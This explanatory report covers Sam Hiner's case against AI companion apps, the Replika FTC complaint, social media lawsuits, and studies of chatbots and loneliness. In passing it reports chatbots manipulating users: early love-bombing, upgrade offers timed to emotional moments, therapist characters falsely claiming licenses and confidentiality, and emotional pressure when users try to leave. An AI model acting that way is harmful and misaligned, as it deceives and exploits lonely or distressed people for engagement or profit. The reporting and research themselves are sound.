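# Sam Hiner's public arguments on AI companions, the attention economy and young people

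## From social media feeds to AI companions: how Hiner's argument developed

Sam Hiner is an American activist and the co-founder and executive director of the Young People's Alliance (YPA), a youth advocacy group that lobbies state legislators and Congress. He first campaigned against the way social media companies design their feeds. He now applies much of the same argument to AI companions, which are chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that people turn to for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. He argues that companion makers hold people's attention by exploiting loneliness, which repeats and deepens the harms of social media. He wants the law to restrict human-like design and hold the companies accountable for the harm they cause.

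Hiner and a friend, Mick Tobin, founded YPA in May 2020, while Hiner was in high school. It grew once the two reached college and set up chapters at the University of North Carolina (UNC) and Duke. By January 2026 it had 65 chapters and 1,800 members, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Sam Hiner ’25 advocates for young people* (2026). The group also works on housing, road safety and child marriage. Hiner connects these issues by saying that his generation lacks "opportunity, affordability and community". His interest in technology relates to the lack of community.

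His argument rests on the idea of the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time and attention to earn money from it. Social media companies offer free services and sell advertisers access to the users, so every extra minute of scrolling is worth money to them. That gives them a reason for engagement optimization, which means designing or training a product so that people use it longer and more often. A feed's software logs what each user watches and shares, predicts which posts will hold that user's attention next, and ranks them accordingly. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points where someone might stop. At a 2026 Senate hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Rachel Lanier, a trial lawyer whose firm sued Meta and YouTube, compared such features to slot machines.

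A language model writes each of an AI companion's replies, so there are no posts to rank as there are in a social media feed. The maker decides how the character sounds, what it remembers and how warmly it talks. Torney (2025), testifying to the Senate for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, defined companions by their primary purpose of meeting social needs such as companionship, romance or mental health support. Optimizing a companion for engagement would mean adjusting the character and its replies until people come back more often.

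### House Bill 644 and its successor

In the spring of 2023 Hiner, then a sophomore at UNC, was commuting to Raleigh, the state capital, to win support for a bill that YPA had put together. He told Chapelboro, a local news site, that platforms use a young person's past activity to build a profile, which then determines the posts and advertisements they see next. Hiner called the result an "infinite, targeted scroll of content" and blamed it for body negativity, extremism and an inability to put the phone down. He argued that if the law stopped companies from building profiles of minors, they could no longer create the "echo chambers that get users addicted". Young people would instead see posts from friends and posts that were generally popular.

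The bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Social Media Algorithmic Control in IT Act* (2023), followed that reasoning closely. It covered platforms with more than a million monthly users in the United States and barred them from using a minor's data to recommend content or select advertising. Platforms could not use even the list of accounts a minor follows to rank posts, though they could show those accounts' posts in chronological order. Adults could get personalized feeds if they consented, and the platform had to work fully for anyone who refused.

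Users would state their age, and a platform that relied on a child's false answer would not be liable. No one would need an identity check, but a thirteen-year-old could get the adult version by typing a different birth year.

The bill relied on North Carolina's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices for enforcement. Its long title mentions only "willful" violations, but the operative section covers any violation. The attorney general could sue, and so could individuals harmed by a violation, under a private right of action. The condition that they be harmed matters because a plaintiff would have had to connect the misuse of data to an injury, and researchers were (and are) arguing about that link. The bill also set up a 21-member data privacy task force to report each year on social media and mental health. One seat went to a YPA representative, whom the governor would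 appoint on the recommendation of the organization's head. YPA had thus helped write a bill that gave it a vote on a body advising on its own cause, although NC Child, another advocacy group, got the same arrangement.

Sixty-two House members from both parties, more than half the chamber, signed on to the bill, according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Sam Hiner*. Hiner recalled that the companies told legislators any regulation would "break the algorithms". *House Bill 644*, by the legislative staff lawyer McCraw (2023), listed three committees still ahead of the bill in April 2023, including Appropriations and Rules. The bill did not become law.

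Its sponsor, the Republican Jeff McNeely, tried again in 2025 with House Bill 860. According to Patterson's (2025) summary for legislators, *House Bill 860*, the new version kept the YPA seat and the ban on using minors' data, and strengthened the right to sue by letting minors seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The bill also went beyond data to regulate product design. Carolina Journal reported that platforms would have to turn off notifications and autoplay for minors by default and hide reaction counts. A House committee approved the bill unanimously on June 17, 2025, and sent it to Appropriations.

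House Bill 301, a rival proposal to set age limits for holding a social media account, advanced further. According to Carolina Journal, it passed the House 106–6 in May 2025, a Senate committee revived it the following April, and the full Senate then voted unanimously to ban accounts for children under 14. Legislators of both parties evidently found it easier to keep children off social media than to change how it works. Hiner had asked for changes to how it works, and said of social media in 2023, "We're not trying to get rid of it."

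In Congress, senators from both parties sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms responsible for designing their services to protect children. DiCarlo (2025) reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting that the bill looked set to pass in 2024 but stalled in the House, and that its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. Opponents including the American Civil Liberties Union warned that it could restrict speech. For Hiner, the bill is similarly a good precedent for winning cross-party support but a much less encouraging one for turning that support into law.

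### The courts move first

Two juries held social media companies accountable in March 2026, which legislators had not done. The cases were decided on different grounds. On April 7, the news outlet NC Newsline released a 14-minute interview with Hiner about holding such companies accountable. The interview's summary, NC Policy Watch's *Sam Hiner of the Young People’s Alliance* (2026), lists him among the advocates who welcomed the verdicts.

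A young woman sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles, saying that the attention-grabbing design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her to both at an early age. On March 25 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, Fortune (2026) reported. The companies asked for a new trial, relying in part on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on June 9, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She wrote that substantial evidence showed that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2026). Meta replied that the plaintiff's theory was an improper way around Section 230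 and the First Amendment. Both companies appealed in July.

The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge ruled on the state's separate claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million for a youth mental health program and to delete certain accounts, as Lopez (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that he also imposed new safeguards for children and likened the platforms to factories. The two sums total $942 million. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated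 Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

The California case is more useful to Hiner. He has said since 2023 that a feed's design does harm independently of any single post on it, and a judge has now accepted that claim for one plaintiff, subject to appeal. The New Mexico case supports another of his arguments, that nobody should rely on the companies' own assurances.

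In a third judgment, on October 21, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The case was not about addiction, but the state won under its Unfair Practices Act, the same type of law that House Bill 644 would have used. Jurors counted 43,899,720 willful violations at up to $5,000 each, for a theoretical total of $219 billion before the judge reduced it (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). An unfair-practices law can be a serious threat when a state can count each violation separately.

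### Carrying the argument over

YPA had turned to chatbots well before this. By November 2024, its research and policy director, Noah Coffman, had been working on federal chatbot rules for almost a year, according to *A Parents Guide*, an episode of the parents' podcast Scrolling 2 Death. The work therefore began within a year of the House Bill 644 campaign, and YPA applied most of that campaign's reasoning to chatbots.

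Hiner starts with an experience he expects his listeners to share, staying on an app longer than they meant to. He told North Carolina legislators that there were "manipulative design features keeping us online even when we don't want to be online". He infers that the product is at fault, not the users' weak character. He attributes the design to how platforms make money, telling Chapelboro that they keep showing targeted material to people who have said they don't want it because they earn their income from advertising that resonates. He concludes from his dealings with the companies that they won't reform unless the law makes them, and said of their response to House Bill 644 that there was "little effort on their part to change anything". This part of his argument doesn't depend on a product using AI or even having a feed.

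The argument about companions adds a claim about emotion. Hiner appeared on Scrolling 2 Death in January 2026, and the show's summary of the conversation, *Is your child's best friend an AI?* (2026), says that Character.AI, Replika and others intentionally design bots to simulate love, pride and attachment, and that children form deep bonds in return. (The wording is the show's.) A companion would appeal to the wish for someone to care, whereas a feed appeals to curiosity or outrage. YPA has made the same accusation in a complaint about Replika to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency.

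The argument then goes beyond comparing feeds with companions and claims that feeds help cause the loneliness that companions are sold to relieve. A column in the Richmond Times-Dispatch, which the Young People's Alliance (YPA) lists among its publications, describes young people as more connected online and yet more isolated than ever. It says that many teenagers turn at their loneliest to artificial companions, which pull them further from other people. The worry is relationship displacement, in which people shift time and emotional effort from other people to a chatbot. YPA's Substack newsletter takes up the same theme in a rougher tone. One post imagines Mark Zuckerberg leading his users toward a future in which "our thoughts and relationships are replaced with AI girlfriends". Reletter's *Young People's Alliance* lists Hiner and two colleagues as the newsletter's writers, so the line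 is best read as the organization's.

Zuckerberg is a convenient target because his company offers both products in the analogy, social media and AI companions. Meta has put companions on Facebook and Instagram, and he has promoted AI "friends" for people who feel they have too few. Public Citizen (2026) describes this as a shift from connecting people with each other to connecting them with the technology. In May 2025, YPA joined Fairplay and ParentsSOS in a letter asking Meta to stop offering companion bots to anyone under 18. The signatories wrote that no promises about guardrails would be enough (Fairplay, 2025).

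That letter marks a change of position. In 2023 Hiner wanted to repair social media because he thought it was worth keeping as a way for people to meet friends and learn about the world. A companion without its simulated affection has no such earlier purpose to return to, or at least YPA doesn't point to one. So the group asks for companions to be removed for minors, which is closer in spirit to House Bill 301 than to the bill Hiner helped write.

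### How far the analogy goes

Others have drawn the same parallel between social media and AI companions. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who have done much to popularize the case against social media for children, write in After Babel that many of the same companies are now building social chatbots and making familiar promises about reducing loneliness. That is a good reason for distrust, but it provides little evidence about whether chatbots affect people in the same way as social media.

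Social media feeds and AI companions can make money in different ways. Hiner's 2023 account centred on advertising, but some companions rely on subscriptions; xAI, for instance, put its animated companions in a mode for paying users. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of chat brings in no revenue and adds to computing costs, so on cost alone the ideal subscriber would pay and never use the service. The company needs people not to cancel, and affection may achieve that better than long sessions do. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) accordingly describes companions as "designed for attachment, not just engagement", and the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the industry, has adopted the phrase "attachment economy" from its podcast guest Zak Stein. This seems a better description than Hiner's original one. His conclusion still stands, since a company that profits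 from attachment has a motive to cultivate dependence, but time spent becomes a poor measure of the harm. Hiner's original account fits Meta's companions well enough, because they run on platforms funded by advertising.

The other large difference is that a feed arranges what other people have posted, while a companion chatbot writes the messages itself. Two of the three harms Hiner named in 2023, body negativity and extremism, came largely from seeing other people's posts. Only the third, not being able to stop, applies to a private chat without further argument. His worry about echo chambers might also apply if a chatbot agrees with whatever its user says.

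Hiner's remedy applies less well to AI companions than his diagnosis does. House Bill 644 regulated the use of personal data to recommend posts and select advertisements, so a company could comply fully while its companion told a fourteen-year-old that it loved her. The difference between feeds and companions helps his argument on liability, however, because Section 230 protects companies from claims over what their users post, and a companion's replies come from the company's own model. Judge Kuhl had to separate Instagram's design from its content. A companion's affectionate sentence is arguably both design and content, which makes it harder to blame on a third party but easier to defend as speech.

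It is still unclear how much harm feeds do. In a 2019 analysis of surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Such correlations can't settle the question either way, because a small average can hide serious harm to a few, and because unhappy teenagers may go online more. The psychologist Candice Odgers made the latter point against Haidt in a 2024 review of his book *The Anxious Generation*. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in late 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health at the population level.

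Some of the better causal evidence favors Hiner. In a 2022 study, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different dates in the mid-2000s, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But those were college students using a site that did not yet have the feeds Hiner objects to, and the researchers identified unfavorable comparison with peers as the likely mechanism. A chatbot offers no peers to compare oneself with. These differences make the strongest causal study on his side of the social media debate one of the hardest to apply to AI companions.

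The 2026 verdicts don't close that gap. A civil jury decides whether a product more likely than not harmed a particular plaintiff, and a product can harm one person even if its average effect across millions is tiny. Harm to that one person is enough for a damages claim. A law that changes the product for every minor needs a further reason, either that the harm is common or that it is grave enough to justify protecting everyone from something that happens to a few.

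## The claim that AI companions exploit loneliness

Another reason Hiner gives for concern about AI companions is loneliness, which he considers already widespread in his generation. In January 2025, when YPA filed its complaint about Replika, he said the makers of such bots wanted "to manipulate people into spending more time online" rather than offer authentic connection (Chow, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, TIME, 2025). He added that the bots could worsen an existing loneliness crisis.

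Ten months later, Hiner gave a fuller version of the argument in Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*. He called AI companions a "crutch" for children, saying they can entertain and "temporarily fill that loneliness gap" while "weakening their ability to connect with other people". Because he accepts that a companion can comfort a lonely teenager, a finding that people feel better after a chat would not refute him. His claim is about what happens over months, and it depends on lonely teenagers continuing to rely on companions rather than using them only for a while.

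His wording has become stronger since then. In April 2026 he welcomed a House bill to ban AI companions for minors and described the companions as "designed to addict and isolate us", according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Saying that companions are designed to isolate people is a much stronger accusation than saying that they do so as a side effect. A company can profit from the time people spend with a companion without caring whether they have friends. Hiner's argument needs only the weaker claim, which also fits the evidence about Replika better.

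### From loneliness to dependence

Hiner's statements and the Replika complaint together make a chain of six steps:

1. The company aims its advertising at lonely people and promises them relief.
2. It gives the chatbot a personality, memories and apparent feelings, so that using it feels like knowing someone.
3. The chatbot sends affectionate or romantic messages very early. Hiner calls this "love-bombing", a term for overwhelming a new partner with affection to gain a hold over them.
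4. The user becomes attached.
5. The company uses the attachment to sell upgrades or to keep the user online.
6. The user puts less time and effort into other people, gets worse at being with them, and ends up lonelier than before.

An AI companion company exploits loneliness only if it misleads its customers, uses their attachment against them, or leaves them needing the product more than when they started. Charging lonely people for companionship isn't exploitation in itself, just as a restaurant doesn't exploit hunger by charging for food. Each of the three accusations is harder to prove than the one before. Anyone can save an advertisement or take a screenshot, but only the company knows why it built a feature, and it would take a long study to find out what happened to a user's friendships.

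### The complaint against Replika

YPA, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project jointly filed the complaint, which asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company that makes Replika. Encode is a youth group that works on AI policy, and the Tech Justice Law Project was already suing Character.AI. *Replika Controversy 2026*, a post by a pseudonymous Replika user who reviews companion apps, gives the complaint's length as 67 pages (Alex, 2026). Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, and the agency doesn't have to act on the request.

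Replika users choose a name and gender for an animated figure and exchange text messages with it. The app has a free version and a premium version sold by the month or for life, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic roleplay phenomenon*.

Encode cited the federal ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices as the legal basis. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can win on either ground without proving that the company intended harm.

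The deception claims mostly concern what Luka told people before they signed up. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* says Luka's advertisements promised vulnerable people therapeutic and emotional benefits that had not been clinically validated, and that other advertisements made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. The groups also accuse Luka of misstating scientific studies, inventing satisfied customers, and attaching real people's social media handles to the testimonials to make them look genuine.

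These are the easiest allegations to check. An investigator can compare an advertisement with the study it cites, or ask Luka to identify the customer behind a testimonial. The advertisements also document the first step in Hiner's chain, since they show whom the company was trying to reach. But a false testimonial would be illegal for any product, and if the FTC acted on these claims alone, Luka could rewrite its advertisements without changing the companion.

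The complaint's claims about design are closer to Hiner's argument. The Tech Justice Law Project says Luka made its chatbots seem as human as possible, leading users into unhealthy attachments to a commercial product. Chow describes characters in the app with elaborate backstories about their families and past relationships, and a "diary" of their supposed thoughts and feelings. Luka's advertisements boast that users forget they are talking to an AI, so the Tech Justice Law Project doesn't have to infer that the design is human-like.

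It is less clear that the design deceives anyone. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI friend presumably knows that it is software, and can become attached to it anyway. The unfairness test suits that situation better because it doesn't require a false belief. But it does require a substantial injury, and under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact is not ordinarily enough. Loneliness, the harm Hiner cares about most, is therefore hard to bring under the law his group invoked. Financial harm fits that law much more easily, and the complaint's most concrete design allegation is about money.

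### The blurred picture

While a user is chatting with a Replika character, the character sends a "romantic" image that is too blurred to make out. When the user taps it, a pop-up offers the premium version. According to Chow, the groups also allege that the characters send messages about upgrading at especially emotional or sexual points in a conversation.

The obvious defense is that this is how free apps make money. Alex, who reports having seen both practices, calls the blurred picture annoying but predictable, like the locked features on Tinder and Duolingo, and objects much more to offers that arrive in the middle of an emotional conversation. That distinction seems right, though the blurred picture is also a little worse than Alex allows. A dating app that blurs a photo is visibly selling something, whereas Replika's sales pitch starts as a gesture from a character whom the user may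 think of as a partner, and the user learns it was an advertisement only after responding.

Before the groups filed, FTC staff had warned companies not to exploit people's attachment to a chatbot by "inducing people to pay for more services". The warning appeared in the FTC's *Succor Borne Every Minute*, guidance reposted by New York University, which applied the same principle to how a chatbot responds when a customer tries to cancel. Such guidance doesn't bind a court, but it means YPA wasn't asking the agency to adopt an unusual theory.

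Screenshots can prove that the blurred pictures and upgrade messages exist, but not that Luka times its offers to catch people when they are most emotional. The software might make an offer when it detects an intimate conversation, or it might make one after a fixed number of messages, in which case some offers would appear at intimate moments by chance. Luka's code and internal tests would show which it does.

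The evidence also fits a slightly different accusation from Hiner's, which referred to "time online". Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, said the platform exploited people for their "time, money, and personal data". Ava Smithing, then YPA's advocacy and operations director, told The Independent that Replika used artificial intimacy "to make users emotionally dependent for profit". Smithing's accusation best fits the blurred picture, which turns a free user into a paying one.

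### Love-bombing, attachment and displacement

The groups could draw on evidence of early intimacy beyond their own screenshots. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika characters gave users presents and started conversations about confessing love, and users grew attached in as little as two weeks. So the behavior that Hiner calls love-bombing does occur, but his term also implies a plan, which is an inference. Luka may have trained its characters to speed up intimacy. Or the characters may have done so without such training, because a language model tends to continue in the tone of a conversation and many people open Replika hoping for romance, and Luka may have noticed and left them alone because it was good for business. Hiner could fairly object to either, but only the first is "love-bombing" in the ordinary sense.

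Users' reactions provide some evidence of attachment. When Luka restricted sexual roleplay in 2023, PC Gamer reported anger from people who felt the company had suddenly taken away something they relied on. Some also said their companions had become worse at ordinary conversation. People don't usually react that way to changes in an app they don't care much about. But the protest can't show how common such attachment is, because indifferent users had no reason to post about the change.

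Displacement is the least documented step in the argument. The groups relied on other people's research to say that Replika increases the *risk* of relationship displacement, along with addiction and offline anxiety. A YPA post on LinkedIn, reproduced alongside Encode's announcement, says that users choose companions that are always available, and that these "atrophy their abilities to build healthy relationships with other people". Hiner's comparison to a crutch makes the same point. Someone might plausibly lose the habit of dealing with friends who are busy, bored or annoyed, but a screenshot of a chat can't show this happening. As with social media, people who are already withdrawn may also be more likely to use the product.

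The complaint also only partly fits Hiner's concern for the young, because most of the practices it describes would be just as objectionable if every user were an adult. Replika is officially for adults, but Hiner says many teenagers get past its safeguards, and the Tech Justice Law Project says several of the advertisements targeted teenagers directly. An Italian regulator gave this some support in May 2025, when it fined Luka €5 million for privacy violations that, by Alex's account, included the lack of an effective age check.

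### Luka's side

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika in 2017, has said she hoped it would give lonely people a supportive friend who would always be there. Hiner accuses the company of selling something close to this. Both agree that Replika is meant to offer lonely people something like friendship, but they disagree about whether software can do so without taking advantage of the people who accept it.

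Luka did not respond to Chow's repeated requests for comment on the complaint, or to The Independent. Earlier, in 2024, after researchers documented Replika characters encouraging self-harm and violence, Kuyda told the Washington Post that nobody can "account for every single possible thing that people say in chat", and that the technology had improved enormously. That is a reasonable answer about stray replies, since a language model's output is hard to predict, but it doesn't explain the blurred picture, because somebody at the company had to build the pop-up behind it.

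The 2023 dispute over sexual roleplay is more ambiguous. Luka said it had never intended the app for that purpose, and users responded by pointing to advertisements that promised sexual relationships. If they were right, Luka's marketing was already at odds with its account of the product two years before YPA complained. On the other hand, a company that cared only about dependence would hardly have taken away the feature its most devoted customers wanted. (Italy had temporarily banned the app that same year, so Luka may have had other reasons.)

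In February 2026 Kuyda argued that industry standards, not lawmakers, should guide AI therapy apps. Alex, summarizing Kuyda's interview with MindSite News, says Kuyda cited a study as evidence that Replika reduces loneliness and suicidal thoughts. That would be a serious defense if it held up, because the FTC must weigh a product's benefits against its injuries under the unfairness test. But the groups accuse Luka of overstating this kind of claim.

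### What the FTC has done

The complaint arrived just after Andrew Ferguson had taken over as FTC chairman. In September 2024, he had written that "regulators should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was discussing targeted advertising, but the objection applies at least as well to a complaint about affection. Hiner was still optimistic. He pointed to bipartisan support for regulating social media and said that the threat from companions would be "compelling to everybody". By March 2026, fourteen months after the filing, the FTC had taken no formal action against Luka, according to Alex.

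YPA tried again in June 2025, as one of 22 organizations behind the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). The groups sent this complaint to the FTC and to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing board. It concerns "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, where users create characters that run on the company's language model. The most popular of these on Character.AI had 46 million interactions.

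The complainants tested the characters by asking about their qualifications. One on Meta's service claimed to be licensed in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. On Character.AI, the complainants created a trauma therapist and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The character told them it had a license in North Carolina and gave a license number. Characters also promised confidentiality, although both services' policies let the companies use what people type for purposes including marketing.

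A chatbot's false claim to be licensed is stronger evidence of deception than anything about simulated affection, because a chatbot can't hold a counseling license and a person in distress might well rely on the claim. It also complicates Hiner's view of motive. Nobody had instructed the trauma therapist chatbot to lie about its license, and its description suggested that it didn't have one. The companies may still be responsible for selling a product that does this, but the test shows that a chatbot can mislead vulnerable people even if nobody designed it to.

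The FTC did take up companions that September, voting 3–0 to send orders to seven companies under section 6(b) of its governing statute, which lets it demand information for a study of a market. The recipients were Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka was not among them. The agency's tone was less hostile than YPA's. Its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* describes AI as a young technology of "remarkable promise".

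The FTC can go to court to enforce such orders. But a 6(b) study is not a law enforcement investigation, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained, and the agency usually limits one to five to ten firms, so Luka's absence doesn't mean the FTC cleared the company. Character.AI and Meta, the targets of the June complaint, both received orders, though they were prominent enough that the FTC might have chosen them even without the complaint.

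The FTC's questions were close to Hiner's own. In its letter to the companies, the FTC (2025) asked how they "monetize user engagement", develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. The FTC did not include Luka in the study, so it did not ask for answers that could show whether Luka times its offers to emotional moments and what it knew about the effects on its users.

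## Do AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Hiner accepts that an AI companion can comfort a lonely teenager for a while. The people who disagree with him most think this understates the benefit. If a housebound widow has only a chatbot to talk to, telling her that a friend would be better doesn't help her find one.

In a 2025 essay for The New Yorker, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that severe loneliness is miserable and that the people who suffer most from it often can't find human company. He thinks it would be cruel to deny them a substitute that works. But loneliness, like hunger, pushes people to do something about it, and Bloom fears that a companion that removes the feeling will also remove the push. His concern is close to Hiner's "crutch" argument, except that Bloom worries mainly about people who still have alternatives.

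Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has supplied most of the experimental evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues paid online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among people who chatted with the companion, and by about the same among those who chatted with a stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing got lonelier. The groups were small (54 people with the companion, 46 with the stranger), and a chat with a stranger on a work platform is a weak standard for human company.

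A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, suggests why chatbots can relieve loneliness. A chatbot instructed to be caring reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant running on the same model reduced it by 2.1. A bot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion did not reduce it. The researchers attributed most of the difference to whether people felt heard. So the comfort comes largely from the human-like manner that Hiner wants the law to restrict.

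Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, but the result is hard to dismiss. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity, but even they grant that the apps may offer cheap and accessible emotional support.

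### Lonely people and heavy users

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in 2025 in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants who spent longer with it were lonelier, socialized less with other people and showed more signs of dependence. This fits Hiner's argument but doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether people typed or talked, but participants chose how long to spend, and lonely people may well choose to spend longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), so the tiny overall fall in loneliness during the month may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

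The same difficulty affects a Stanford survey of more than a thousand Character.AI users. People with few social ties who went to the chatbots for emotional support had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The result ought to worry Bloom, who has these people in mind, although the isolated people who are already worst off may be the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

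Following the same people over time helps somewhat. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries every four months for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reported that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and that 26 to 30 percent reported social use of chatbots at any one time. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

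Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and chatbot use may in turn make them lonelier. The evidence for the second effect, which Hiner's argument depends on, is weaker. It rests on a single survey question about feeling emotionally isolated. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted any loss of connection. The researchers called the analysis exploratory and urged caution.

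In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing Hiner's mechanism, relationship displacement. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The associations were modest. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent, on average, about 0.15 of a standard deviation less time with others.

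This is the pattern Hiner would predict. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use, so they can't tell whether using chatbots led people to spend less time with friends or people turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. How heavily people used Character.AI in the first survey had no direct relationship with their well-being a year later. The most intensive users were also less likely to return for the second survey, so they were underrepresented in it.

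The best causal evidence comes from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, with software blocking more than thirty services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that follow-up survey.

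An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is small, and the participants knew which group they were in. They had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone deeply attached to it. But AI use did reduce contact with other people in this randomized experiment, and skeptics of displacement have no comparable experiment to support their view.

This is odd support for Hiner, though, because hardly any of these people were using AI as a companion. About 84 percent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected. Some participants said that during the break they had taken their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues instead. Apparently a chatbot can displace people without acting as a companion, just by answering questions that users would otherwise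 have asked someone else.

### How long the comfort lasts

De Freitas and his colleagues tested whether the relief lasts beyond one conversation. In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt each day. Each session lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, and on most days the companion users were less lonely after their session than the comparison group.

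The relief seems to have been momentary, as the daily drops in loneliness didn't accumulate. Over the week, loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and at least as fast among the people who had no companion. The researchers suggest that being asked about one's feelings every day may itself come across as caring. The marketing scholar Erik Hermann, whom Schoenberger interviewed for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, praised the work as the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

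Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit:

- Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 students in their first semester at university spend two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting daily with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Loneliness fell by around 9 percent among those who had a human partner, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported.
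- Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to talk to a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and a month later the word games had proved the more habit-forming of the two, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

The student trial should interest Hiner most, because new students resemble his organization's members about as closely as the participants in any experiment so far. It supports his view that companions are a poor substitute for other people. It also suggests that giving first-year students one another's phone numbers could be an alternative that costs almost nothing.

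Neither trial found that companions made people lonelier, which weakens the stronger version of Hiner's claim. But Guingrich and Graziano's sample was too small to rule out an effect like the one Zhao and colleagues found, so the result doesn't establish that companions are harmless. The optimists' hopes haven't had a fair test either, because participants in the week-long experiment began at about 37 out of 100 for loneliness, which doesn't describe people with nobody to talk to. Someone who is housebound might gain much more from a daily conversation than a paid volunteer with a social life, and none of these trials would show it.

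### Clingy chatbots and warm ones

Hiner blames design meant to keep users engaged. But any chatbot with a convincingly human manner might have the same effects, even if its maker had no interest in keeping anyone online. A law banning manipulative tactics would fix the problem Hiner describes, but not any effects caused by the human manner itself.

The clearest evidence that AI companions try to keep users engaged comes from how they respond to goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o pose as a user on six companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply used emotional pressure, for example by expressing hurt, ignoring the goodbye or hinting at a secret.

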